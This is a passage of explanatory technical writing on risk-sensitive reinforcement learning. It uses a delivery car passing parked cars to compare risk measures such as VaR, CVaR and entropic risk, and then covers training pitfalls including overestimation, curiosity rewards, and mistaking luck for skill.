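At the 5% level, the value at risk (VaR) is 1 minute for the fast car and 2 for the slow one, because collisions are too rare to affect it. VaR can also miss a danger when each small part of it is measured separately. At a level of 7 in 10,000, a single fast pass has a VaR of 1 minute. Two passes together have nearly a 10 in 10,000 chance of a collision, so their joint VaR is 2,002 minutes.

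### Variance and exponential costs

A variance penalty replaces the expected cost with

$$\mathbb{E}[C] + \lambda \operatorname{Var}(C),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the aversion. The variance is about 2,000 for the fast car and 400 for the slow one, so even a small $\lambda$ makes slow driving the better option. García and Fernández object that variance penalises good surprises as much as bad ones. Suppose a safe detour takes either 2 or 30 minutes with equal probability. It is never slower than refusing, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ it scores 16 + 0.1 × 196 = 35.6, which is worse than 30. A low variance can also hide great danger. If every pass ended in a collision, the variance would be zero.

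Entropic risk penalises only high costs. It is the certain equivalent that Howard and Matheson introduced to MDPs in 1972, written here for costs:

$$\rho_\beta(C) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta C}\big], \qquad \beta > 0.$$

Since $e^{\beta C}$ grows faster than $C$, one very long delay weighs more than many short ones that add up to the same time. With $\beta = 0.001$, the result for the fast car is

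$$1 + 1{,}000 \log\big(1 + 0.0005\,(e^{2}-1)\big) \approx 4.2.$$

For small $\beta$, entropic risk is close to $\mathbb{E}[C] + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\operatorname{Var}(C)$. This approximation gives only 3.0 for the fast car because it leaves out terms that a rare, severe loss also strongly affects.

As $\beta$ rises from zero, driving fast is best until about 0.0002, driving slowly is best until about 0.0035, and refusing is best after that. If the car can't refuse, driving fast becomes best again above about 1.6, where entropic risk is already close to the worst case. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* that this pattern is general. The values of $\beta$ fall into a finite number of intervals with one optimal policy in each, and their algorithm finds all of these policies.

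This helps because $\beta$ is hard to interpret and depends on the unit of cost. If an engineer switched the car's clock from minutes to seconds and left $\beta$ at 0.001, the aversion would become 60 times as strong, and the car would refuse the trip instead of driving slowly. With the complete list of optimal policies, the builder can compare them by a measure that is easier to understand instead of guessing $\beta$.

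Strong entropic aversion also requires a lot of data, because rare disasters dominate the average and the agent must learn how rare they are. Essakine and Vernade (2026) prove in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* that in the hardest environments the number of practice runs needed grows in proportion to $e^{|\beta|G}$, where $G$ is the largest total reward a run can bring. If the 2,000-minute collision penalty stands in for $G$, this factor is about 7 at $\beta = 0.001$ and nearly 500 million at $\beta = 0.01$.

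### Averaging over the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. For costs, the formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_z \Big\{ z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-z)_+\big] \Big\},$$

where $(C-z)_+$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds $z$, or zero if it doesn't. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, use an equivalent description that is easier to apply to the street. An imaginary opponent changes the probabilities to make the average as bad as possible, but can't multiply any of them by more than $1/\alpha$. At the 5% level, the opponent can make a collision 20 times as likely. The fast car then collides on 1 pass in 100, which gives 1 + 0.01 × 2,000 = 21 minutes. At the 0.1% level the factor is 1,000, so the fast car collides on half its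 passes.

CVaR accounts for the severity of rare collisions, unlike VaR, and usually for their frequency, unlike the worst case. It is also easy to interpret, which may be why banking regulators have adopted it. But someone still has to choose $\alpha$. Driving slowly is best for any $\alpha$ between about 0.7% and 80%, and refusing to drive is best below 0.7%. If refusal isn't allowed and $\alpha$ is 1 in 10,000 or less, CVaR equals the worst case, and driving fast is best again.

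The result also depends on how many passes count as one outcome. If the company applies the 5% CVaR to the total cost of a million independent passes, the figures are about 2.09 minutes per pass for fast driving and 2.24 for slow driving, so fast driving is better. Good and bad luck nearly cancel out in such a large total, and the 400 extra collisions become a predictable part of it. Entropic risk stays at 4.2 minutes per pass for fast driving and 2.6 for slow driving, however many passes are counted together, because the entropic risk of a sum of independent costs is the sum of their entropic risks.

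### The price of an injury

To a large extent, the figure of 2,000 minutes for a collision matters more than the choice of risk measure. Under expected cost, the fast car saves 1 minute and adds 4 collisions in 10,000 passes, so driving slowly becomes better once a collision counts as more than 1/0.0004 = 2,500 minutes. Refusing adds another 28 minutes and prevents the last collision in 10,000 passes, so it becomes best once a collision counts as more than 280,000 minutes.

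Designers often set the penalty for a collision by hand, as *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports about research on self-driving cars. Some make it larger for collisions at higher speed. If a fast collision counted as 4,000 minutes and a slow one as 1,000, the expected cost would be 3.0 for driving fast and 2.1 for driving slowly, so the car would drive slowly even if it minimised only expected cost.

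A penalty that looks severe may still allow an absurd amount of harm. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examines published reward functions by calculating the crash rate at which driving would score the same as staying put. Even under the most cautious function, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 would score better than staying put. The same test applies to the delivery car. With a penalty of 2,000 minutes per collision, fast driving and refusing have the same expected loss when $1 + 2{,}000p = 30$, so the objective would favour fast driving even if almost 1 pass in 69 ended in a collision.

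A limit on the probability of harm seems to avoid pricing injuries:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[\text{time}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{collision}) \le \epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon$ at 1 in 10,000, the car drives slowly, and nobody has to say how many minutes an injury is worth. Valuing an injury at anything between 2,500 and 280,000 minutes would have led to the same choice. If the limit were 3 in 10,000 and the car could toss a coin between its two speeds, the limit would correspond to valuing an injury at exactly 2,500 minutes. With a limit, somebody has to choose $\epsilon$ instead of a value for an injury, and still has to explain why it should be 1 in 10,000 and not 2 in 10,000.

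There are still good reasons to prefer a limit, since people can compare it with accident statistics and an inspector can check it against the car's record. But a limit gives the car no incentive to do better than it requires. If slow driving took only one second longer than fast driving, a limit of 5 in 10,000 would still make the car drive fast. A builder can avoid this by also penalising the collisions that the limit allows.

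### When a good plan looks wrong halfway

On a longer trip, the car may have to reconsider its plan as it learns more about the traffic. Suppose the street is empty on nine trips in ten, and the car passes in 1 minute without risk. On the other trips the street is busy, and the car can either drive through slowly, which takes 2 minutes and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collision, or take a 10-minute detour with no risk.

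| 10% CVaR, in minutes | Drive slowly if busy | Detour if busy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | 4 | 10 |
| On reaching the busy street | 22 | 10 |

Before the trip, the worst tenth of outcomes is exactly the busy trips. Driving slowly on those trips gives an average loss of 2 + 0.001 × 2,000 = 4 minutes, so the best plan is to drive slowly. When the car reaches the busy street and recalculates, the worst tenth now means the worst tenth of busy trips. The collision probability within that tenth is 10 times higher, which raises the average loss from driving slowly to 22 minutes, so the detour looks better. If the car switches, it abandons the plan that had the lowest CVaR at the start.

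A risk measure is time-consistent if this kind of reversal cannot happen. Expected cost and entropic risk are time-consistent, but CVaR isn't. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) distinguishes three ways of applying CVaR to a series of decisions:

- **Fixed CVaR** uses the same $\alpha$ at every step, like the car that recalculates. It came from distributional reinforcement learning and is not time-consistent.
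- **Precommitted CVaR** judges everything from the start of the run, so the car keeps to its plan and drives slowly.
- **Nested CVaR** applies the measure at each step to the CVaR of the next step. The car plans the detour from the start and doesn't change its mind.

Nested CVaR can be extremely cautious because it is applied again at each step, which compounds the caution. After two steps at the 10% level, the result may depend only on the worst tenth of the worst tenth of outcomes. In an example from *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), an agent using it accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a very remote chance of losing 5. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) adds that a compounded measure is harder to interpret than a single measure of the total cost.

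Precommitted CVaR is probably closer to what most delivery companies mean by the worst 10% of trips. But it can be hard to defend after an accident. The plan's good average over all trips doesn't help the person the car hit, and an investigator would find that the car reached a busy street and drove on even though a safe detour was available.

### Which objectives allow step-by-step planning

The backward calculation of $V_{\min}$ is an example of dynamic programming, which stores one value for each state. The same method can minimise any expected cost, and entropic risk has a similar recursion:

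$$V_k(s) = \min_a \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, e^{\beta\,[c(s,a,s') + V_{k-1}(s')]},$$

where $c$ is the cost of one step and $k$ is the number of steps left. It works because $e^{\beta(x+y)} = e^{\beta x}e^{\beta y}$. The minutes already spent multiply every option by the same factor and don't affect which one is best.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the expected return and the exponential family are the only continuous measures that dynamic programming can optimise exactly. The result does not cover discontinuous measures such as the worst case, which can jump when a probability rises from zero to a tiny value, and Heger's algorithm optimises the worst case step by step.

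The proof requires that the ranking of the remaining options not depend on rewards already collected or on what might have happened on another branch. CVaR violates the second requirement in the busy-street example. The detour has the better CVaR across busy trips alone, but driving slowly has the better CVaR when the nine empty trips are included. Learning the whole distribution of returns lets an agent estimate the CVaR of a given policy, but it doesn't remove this obstacle.

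When rewards are discounted, a planner using entropic risk must multiply the risk parameter by the discount factor at each step, as *RASR* (2022) shows. This makes the agent less cautious as time passes, so the best action in a given state may depend on the time, even in a task that never ends. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) avoids this by adding up rewards without discounting. If every policy eventually ends the task, a policy that does not change over time is then optimal.

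A planner can still optimise CVaR exactly by adding the cost so far to the state. For a fixed $z$, it minimises the expected excess over $z$, which is an ordinary expected cost once the state includes the minutes the car has spent. The planner repeats this for different values of $z$ and keeps the plan that gives the lowest value of the CVaR formula. In the busy-street example, $z = 2$ gives the right plan and the right CVaR of 4. However, the calculation may become very large because the cost so far can take many values.

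Many researchers therefore tracked the risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. If the imaginary opponent makes busy trips ten times as likely, the 10% level at the start becomes 100% on the busy street, where the car should minimise its average cost. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this method can return a suboptimal policy, no matter how finely the planner divides the risk levels.

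An example shows the error. Suppose half of all trips take 5 minutes. On the other half, the car can choose between a road that always takes 11 minutes and one that takes 1 or 17 minutes with equal probability. The worst half of all trips averages 11 minutes whichever road the car takes. The risk-level method gives 9.8 minutes because it picks the better road separately for each change the opponent could make to the probabilities, whereas a real car has to choose its road before the opponent responds. Hau and colleagues found that a risk-level method does work for VaR.

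Godbout and Durand trace the failures to conflicts between the risk levels that the calculation assigns at different points in a run. They prove that the calculated value is never worse than the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also present an MDP in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting risk level. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level a builder cares about.

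A cheaper alternative is to optimise an entropic bound on CVaR, called entropic value at risk or EVaR:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\beta>0} \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta C}]}{\alpha}.$$

EVaR is always at least as high as CVaR, and for rare disasters it can be far higher. On the street, fast driving has a 5% EVaR of about 970 minutes and a 5% CVaR of 21 minutes, while slow driving has a 5% EVaR of about 800 minutes and a 5% CVaR of 6 minutes. A car that minimised EVaR would not make the trip. A better method is to compute the CVaR of each entropic policy found by Marthe and colleagues' algorithm and choose the policy with the lowest value, which is slow driving.

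### Aversion to chance and aversion to ignorance

All the objectives so far assume that the car knows the probabilities. If it doesn't, the builder can also make it averse to its own ignorance. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, treat the unknown transition probabilities $\tilde P$ as random, and separate the two aims by where the risk measure $\rho$ applies:

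$$\underbrace{\min_\pi \; \rho(C)}_{\text{aversion to chance}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\min_\pi \; \rho\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid \tilde P]\big)}_{\text{aversion to ignorance}}$$

The first applies to how much results vary from run to run when the probabilities are known. The second averages over that variation and applies only to uncertainty about the average.

Suppose people step out on between 0 and 2 passes in 1,000, but the exact rate is unknown. A car designed to guard against this ignorance might assume the highest plausible rate, 2 in 1,000, and minimise its expected cost, while one designed to guard against chance might use the best estimate, 1 in 1,000, and minimise the 5% CVaR.

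| Objective (in minutes) | Fast | Slow | Best speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse to ignorance, rate uncertain | 3.0 | 2.4 | slow |
| Averse to ignorance, rate known to be 1 in 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.2 | fast |
| Averse to chance, in both cases | 21 | 6 | slow |

At first, both cars drive slowly. After enough passes to establish that the rate is 1 in 1,000, the car averse to ignorance speeds up and becomes five times as dangerous, because its objective ignores known risks.

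The two can also disagree about an unfamiliar route. Suppose a side road without pedestrians takes a constant but unmeasured time between 2 and 4 minutes. The car averse to chance prefers the side road, because even 4 minutes is better than the familiar street's CVaR of 6. The car averse to ignorance stays on the familiar street, where it knows the expected cost is 2.0, because the side road might take 4.

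The two kinds of aversion are mathematically close. CVaR with known probabilities is also a worst-case average over altered probabilities, and García and Fernández cite proofs of a similar equivalence for exponential utility. The two differ in how far the probabilities may move. More data narrows the range of plausible step-out rates, but CVaR at the 5% level always allows an outcome's probability to be multiplied by up to 20.

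Even fewer risk measures work with dynamic programming when the probabilities are unknown than when they are known. Benyamine and colleagues consider risk measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes and never rank a better outcome below a worse one. If the unknown probabilities stay the same throughout a run, only the worst case and the best case are compatible with dynamic programming over the original states. If the probabilities are redrawn at every step, the average is also compatible. CVaR and entropic risk are incompatible in both settings.

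Their simplest example shows why the step-by-step equation can fail even for the average return. An agent earns 1 per step until it leaves a state. Its chance of staying is unknown and equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is one half. The correct expected return is about 1.386, but applying the equation to that value gives 1.347. Staying for several steps is evidence that the chance of staying is high, but the equation uses the initial average chance at every step.

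On an unfamiliar street, a builder can guard against both chance and uncertainty about the step-out rate by applying CVaR with the highest plausible rate. If that rate is 2 in 1,000, the 5% CVaR is 41 minutes for fast driving and 10 for slow driving. As the car learns that the true rate is 1 in 1,000, these figures fall to 21 and 6.

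## Training without mistaking luck for skill

A builder can work out the best objective for the delivery car on paper, but the car still has to learn from its own runs, and their results depend partly on luck. Of every 100 cars that make 1,000 fast passes, about 61 will hit nobody. In their records, the only downside of driving fast is the 1 minute it takes. Most training methods reinforce whatever went well, so the builder has to make sure that good results came from the policy and not from luck.

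### Learning the distribution of returns

An ordinary learning agent stores the average return for each state and action. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent stores the whole distribution. Let $Z^\pi(s,a)$ be the random return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. The distributional Bellman equation is

$$Z^\pi(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a,S') + \gamma Z^\pi(S',A'),$$

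where $S'$ is the random next state, $A'$ is the policy's action there, and $D$ means that both sides have the same distribution. The mean of $Z$ is the ordinary action value $Q$, a definition that *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) applies to self-driving cars.

Suppose an agent makes two fast passes in a row, a collision counts as 2,000 minutes, there is no discounting, and the trip continues after a collision. The two passes' total return is −2 with probability of about 0.999, −2,002 with probability of about 0.001, and −4,002 about once in 4 million trips. An ordinary agent would store only the mean, −4.0.

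A neural network can represent such a distribution by its quantiles. The $\tau$-quantile is the value that the return falls below with probability $\tau$. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, use a network that takes $\tau$ as an input and outputs the matching quantile. To train it, they use quantile regression, which in its simplest form has the loss

$$\rho_\tau(\delta) = \big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{\delta<0\}\big|\,|\delta|,$$

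where $\delta$ is the observed return minus the network's estimate, and $\mathbf{1}\{\delta<0\}$ is 1 if the return fell short of the estimate and 0 otherwise. For the 5% quantile, each return below the estimate pulls it down with weight 0.95, and each return above pulls it up with weight 0.05. The pulls balance when 5% of returns lie below the estimate, because 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.95 × 0.05.

The agent doesn't have to wait until the end of a run for a return. After each step it draws two random levels, $\tau$ and $\tau'$, and computes

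$$\delta = r + \gamma Z_{\tau'}(s',a') - Z_\tau(s,a),$$

where $a'$ is the action it would choose next. An older copy of the network supplies $Z_{\tau'}$, so that the target doesn't shift with every update. Hoel and colleagues also smooth the loss near zero.

A cautious agent then picks the action with the highest CVaR, which is the average of all quantiles of the return below $\alpha$. In practice it averages a random sample of these quantiles, which can miss harm that is rare. At the 5% level, on average only 1 in 100 of the sampled quantiles falls among the fast car's collisions. If the agent draws 32 quantiles per decision, it will miss those collisions on 72% of its decisions and drive fast, even if the network's quantile estimates are exactly right.

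### Choosing by quantiles after training for the mean

An agent that trains for the highest average return and switches to lower quantiles only at the end will rely on a learned distribution that describes a policy it no longer follows.

For example, a car can use a ring road, which always takes 9 minutes, or drive for 2 minutes to the street with the parked cars and then pass them at either speed.

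| Plan (delay in minutes) | Average | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Street, then drive fast | 4.0 | 23 |
| Street, then drive slowly | 4.2 | 8 |
| Ring road | 9 | 9 |

A car trained to do best on average learns to drive fast on the street, so its distribution of outcomes for the street route includes the collisions caused by driving fast. If it then chooses by CVaR, it compares 23 for the street with 9 for the ring road and takes the ring road. The best plan by CVaR was to take the street and drive slowly. The car would have driven slowly there, because it would have chosen its speed by CVaR too.

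In this example, the builder can fix the problem by making the agent use lower quantiles to choose actions during training too, including when it computes $a'$. This doesn't guarantee the best policy in general, because CVaR is not time-consistent.

### Early driving simulations

Bernhard and colleagues (2019) combined distributional reinforcement learning before deployment with a risk assessment during driving. According to *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021), this approach made crossing intersections safer. Hoel and colleagues object that it used distributional reinforcement learning in a theoretically inconsistent way that could lead to arbitrary decisions.

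*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) describes an agent in CARLA, a driving simulator, that switched from the mean to a low quantile only for the evaluation. The switch improved nearly every safety measure, but collisions with other cars became more frequent while their impact halved. Whether that is safer depends on how much worse a hard collision is than a light one, and a quantile can reflect that difference only if the reward does.

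Hoel and colleagues' simulated car had to cross intersections where it couldn't see approaching traffic. They trained an ensemble of quantile networks, so that each network $k$ gave its own distribution $Z_{k,\tau}$, and computed two variances:

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\tau\big(\mathbb{E}_k[Z_{k,\tau}]\big)}_{\text{chance}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_k\big(\mathbb{E}_\tau[Z_{k,\tau}]\big)}_{\text{lack of knowledge}}$$

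If either variance exceeded its threshold, a predefined backup policy took over. Taking chance into account let the agent lower its risk by taking more time, and disagreement between the networks let it recognise situations missing from its training. *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) reports that an earlier agent, which measured only this disagreement, avoided all collisions in familiar situations by switching to safe actions. In those situations, a safe action was therefore available whenever the car needed one.

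The variance check would not work for the delivery car without changes. It uses evenly spaced quantiles, and with 32 of them the lowest is at about 3%. Collisions are far rarer than that at either speed, so the check would estimate zero variance for both. The builder would need at least 2,000 quantiles to detect the fast car's collisions and at least 10,000 to detect the slow car's.

*Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (2021) notes that policies trained to reduce risk are often too conservative when uncertainty is high. It instead accounts for the worst plausible uncertainty in a separate safety check.

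### Harms missing from the data

If the car drives slowly and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of colliding on each pass, it will complete 5,000 passes without a collision about 61% of the time. No loss function can account for the harm from an event that never occurred in training. A run without collisions is also weak evidence of safety, because a fast car would have one about 8% of the time.

Bad luck can do more lasting damage than good luck. Suppose the car tries each speed 1,000 times. There is a 10% chance that it hits somebody during the slow trials, which raises its estimate for slow driving from 2 minutes to 4 or more. If it then switches permanently to driving fast, it collects no more data on slow driving and never corrects the estimate. If it instead wrongly favours fast driving because of a lucky start, it will eventually discover the error as it keeps driving fast.

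A builder can learn more from the same passes by splitting the harm into more common events and measuring those. In 5,000 passes, someone steps out in front of the car about five times on average, and the chance that nobody does is below 1%. The builder can combine this rate with the results of braking tests on a dummy to estimate the probability of a collision without anybody being hit, provided that the tests resemble real step-outs.

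In a simulator, the builder can also make step-outs far more common and correct for it afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. If simulated pedestrians step out on half of all passes instead of 1 in 1,000, each step-out gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 5,000 slow passes there will be about 250 collisions, so the estimated collision rate is 250 × 0.002/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Its standard error is about 6% of the true value. Without importance sampling, the same precision would take about 2.6 million passes. If the builder forgets the weights, the car will learn to drive for a street where somebody steps out on half of all passes. And if the true step-out rate is 2 in 1,000, the estimate will be half what it should be, however many passes the simulator runs.

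Risk-averse objectives make the shortage of data worse because they depend most on the rarest outcomes. With 5,000 passes, the 5% CVaR is estimated from the worst 250, and the 0.1% CVaR from the worst five. Essakine and Vernade prove their exponential lower bound for entropic risk using environments where disaster is just common enough to matter. In these environments, for a cautious agent with risk parameter $\beta$ and a task of $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, the probability of failure is about $e^{-|\beta|H}$. The agent therefore needs about $e^{|\beta|H}$ runs to see one failure, and it must see several to tell which action makes failure less likely.

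Their algorithm nearly matches the lower bound. The best earlier guarantee grew roughly as the square of that number, so a factor of 500 million in the new guarantee was more than $10^{17}$ in the old one. A builder who can measure step-outs and braking separately has a much easier problem than these worst cases.

### Why the best-looking action is overrated

If the car tries each speed 1,000 times and averages the delays, counting a collision as 2,000 minutes, neither average is biased. Over many repetitions, their means would be 2.0 minutes for driving fast and 2.2 for driving slowly. But the lower of the two averages has a mean of only about 1.4 minutes, because in 61% of repetitions the car has no collision at high speed, estimates the fast delay at exactly 1 minute, and chooses to drive fast. The actual delay at the speed it chooses averages about 2.1 minutes per pass.

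When an agent picks the action with the highest of several noisy value estimates, it tends to pick one that it has overestimated by chance. The effect grows with the number of actions. If ten actions are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is on average 1.5 standard deviations too high. An agent that learns from its own estimates of the next state's value also passes this error back to the previous state, because the overestimate becomes part of that state's training target.

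The usual remedy is deliberate pessimism. Many agents train two or more value networks and use the lowest estimate. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* uses a single network that outputs both a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each action. Leaving out a term that encourages varied actions, its target is

$$r + \gamma\big[\mu(s',a') - \beta\,\sigma(s',a')\big].$$

Here $\sigma$ covers only the scatter from the next step, not from the rest of the run. The paper proves that a large enough $\beta$ prevents overestimation, assuming extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution. The method scored highest on four of nine simulated control tasks, each tested with five random seeds. This comparison somewhat favors the method, since the reported scores use the best $\beta$ and network settings for each task.

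The right amount of pessimism varied greatly from task to task, as these final scores for two of them show.

| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 1,132 | 2,643 | 3,364 |
| Lunar lander in strong wind | 266 | 157 | −78 |

The hopper's environment has no built-in randomness, yet pessimism tripled its score, presumably by correcting the agent's own errors. The lander faces random wind and turbulence, and any pessimism made it perform worse. A value of $\beta$ that corrects overestimation is therefore not necessarily a sensible setting for handling risk. In a separate demonstration, a moving point took longer detours around a danger zone as $\beta$ increased, but there was only one training run per setting.

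### Penalising variance

An actor-critic agent has one component that chooses actions and another that estimates their value. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) subtracts an estimate of variance from the value of each action. Earlier versions of the method needed an extra network to learn the variance. This version instead estimates it from how much each value estimate has moved around its running average, or from how much ten copies trained on random halves of the experience disagree.

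The researchers tested the penalty on a grid with a frozen patch in the middle. Rewards on the patch are random but average zero, the same as everywhere else, so an agent that maximizes only the average return has no reason to avoid it. With a simple table of values, the penalty reduced the variance of returns from about 3,000 to 500, or 83%. In a continuous version of the world, the variance fell by 40–50% at a similar mean return. The mean stayed similar partly because the researchers had selected penalties that lowered it by at most 5%.

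The researchers also trained an agent to control a simulated production line for superconducting wire, based on 58,240 real sensor readings. The agent reduced the spread of the wire's critical current (the most it can carry without resistance) by 74%, while the average fell by 6.3%. The researchers had specified the noise themselves and made it larger near the limits of the controls, so the agent could reduce it by staying away from them.

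| Penalty β | Average return | Standard deviation of return | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.8 | 6.78 | 50.8 |
| 0.01 | 56.6 | 2.52 | 52.6 |
| 1 | 58.0 | 4.16 | 53.4 |

The penalty with the smallest spread did not give the best results on the worst runs, so a builder who wants to limit bad outcomes should measure them directly.

It is also uncertain what the penalty measures, since a value estimate can move because rewards are random or because the agent is still learning. Panda and colleagues' proof that training converges requires only that the penalty be bounded, not that it match the true variance, and they acknowledge that the resulting policy may differ from the one the true variance would favour. The penalty also depends on the agent encountering noise. The frozen patch produces noise on every visit, but 1,000 fast passes on the street without a collision would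 give the agent nothing to penalise.

### Curiosity and the noisy TV

In some tasks, rewards are so rare that an agent acting at random almost never finds one. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the example of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent is rewarded only for finding objects or reaching an exit. Designers therefore often add a curiosity reward for exploring. A simple version rewards the agent for its prediction errors, on the assumption that its predictions will be wrong where it still has something to learn.

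Chance breaks this assumption. If a pixel is on with probability $p$, even the best forecast has an average squared error of $p(1-p)$. An agent's error soon falls to zero on a blank wall, but on a television that shows random black and white dots, its average error never falls below 0.25 per pixel. An agent that explores a building for this reward may therefore settle in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

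A delivery car trained with a curiosity reward would have a similar incentive. Once it has learned the collision probabilities, it has nothing left to learn about them, but its average squared error in predicting collisions is still about 0.0005 when it drives fast and 0.0001 when it drives slowly. Its curiosity reward is therefore five times as high at the more dangerous speed.

The remedy is to reward the agent for reducing its knowledge uncertainty. If an agent starts by treating every probability of heads as equally likely, then after 1,000 tosses of a fair coin its squared prediction error is still 0.25, but the variance of its belief about that probability has dropped to about 0.00025. A reward based on that variance fades as the agent learns, as it should. For neural networks, this method works only as well as their estimates of knowledge uncertainty, which are often poor.

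Another approach, random network distillation, rewards an agent for its error in predicting a second, fixed network's output for the current observation. That output involves no chance, so the reward fades as an observation becomes familiar, even if what happens next is random. A television showing endlessly new images could still keep the reward high. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) added this reward to an agent that learned from comparisons between runs, and tested it on *DERAIL*, a set of small diagnostic tasks. The reward improved the agent's score on a grid where every observation included 20 random numbers. But every cell was equally noisy, so the agent couldn't gain by staying in a noisier one, and the result is little evidence of how the reward would work near a television.

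### Copying lucky runs

Some agents learn from past runs by predicting which action was taken, given the state and the return that followed. The builder then asks for a high return, and the agent takes the actions that preceded high returns in the data. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster et al., 2022) describes how this fails when returns depend on chance.

If a log has equal numbers of fast and slow passes, and only fast passes achieved its best return of −1 minute, an agent asked for −1 will always drive fast. It will do so even if half of all fast passes ended in a collision. Raising the collision penalty from 2,000 minutes to a million makes no difference, because passes that ended in a collision don't match the requested return.

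The builder can remove luck from the labels by giving each run the average return of all runs that made the same choices. If the penalty for a collision is 10,000 minutes, every fast pass gets −6 and every slow pass gets −3, regardless of its outcome. An agent asked for the best return, now −3, drives slowly. In longer tasks, two runs rarely make exactly the same choices, so the builder has to group similar runs, and the groups must not depend on which runs were lucky.

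### Mistaking a risk for a choice

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from somebody's behaviour. Many such methods build on maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that a demonstrator produces a whole run $\xi$ with probability

$$p(\xi) \propto e^{R(\xi)},$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the total reward of the run. Freire and colleagues point out that this treats the demonstrator as able to follow almost any high-reward run at will. In a random environment, people choose actions but not their results.

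The RiskyPath task isolates the mistake of treating luck as skill. The agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe two-step path, or try a shortcut that leads straight to the goal half the time and otherwise to a state worth −100. If each reward is counted once, the shortcut averages −49.5. But if arriving a step earlier is worth one extra point, the formula makes the successful shortcut $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely as the safe path, and gives landing in the −100 state a probability of practically zero.

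Freire and colleagues trained each method 15 times on demonstrations by an optimal expert, who took the safe path. The maximum entropy method performed poorly, as they had predicted. Maximum *causal* entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which models the demonstrator as choosing one action at a time without knowing what will happen next, performed well. Methods that used single actions instead of whole runs also avoided the mistake. The task has only four states, so it is a quick test for any new method. However, passing it doesn't show that a method can handle a disaster as rare as a collision.

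The maximum entropy method could infer the wrong goal from a careful driver who always passes parked cars slowly. It assumes the driver could have chosen a fast pass on which nobody stepped out, so slow driving looks like a preference for low speed rather than a precaution against hitting people. A car that learned this preference might drive slowly on empty roads and still place too little weight on avoiding collisions.

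### Forecasting events that happen only once

Luck is hardest to average out when each event happens only once, as with an election. Levy trained language models by reinforcement learning to forecast such events. The obvious reward compares the forecast with the outcome, for example by their squared difference. Correct probabilities earn the best average reward over many events, but on a single event they often score worse than wrong ones. If the event is a die landing on six, a forecast of 0 scores better than the correct forecast of one in six on five rolls out of six.

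The correct forecast's average advantage reaches twice its standard error after about 80 rolls. For an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, a forecast of the true probability reaches the same margin over a forecast of zero after about 160,000 outcomes.

Levy tested how much this noise hurts by training models on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one group of models based on the correct answer. For a second group, Levy randomly replaced each correct answer with 0 or 100, using the answer as the percentage chance of 100, so 30 became 100 in 30% of cases. Levy rewarded a third group only for using the right format.

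| Reward based on | Share of correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| The true answer | about 75% |
| A random outcome | about 65% |
| Format only | about 67.5% |

Accuracy after training on random outcomes varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. Even allowing for that variation, it was clearly worse than after training on the true answers. Levy's conclusion that the noise usually did active harm is less certain, because the results for random outcomes and format-only training were only one standard deviation apart.

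Nobody knows the true probability of an election result, so Levy used prices from the prediction market Polymarket as a substitute, on the 512 questions with the most trading. With training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from −1.66 to about −0.42 on a measure of agreement with the market, where higher is better. The much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scored −0.62. This doesn't show that the smaller model forecasts events better, because the score only measures agreement with the market. A model trained this way will also learn the market's mistakes.

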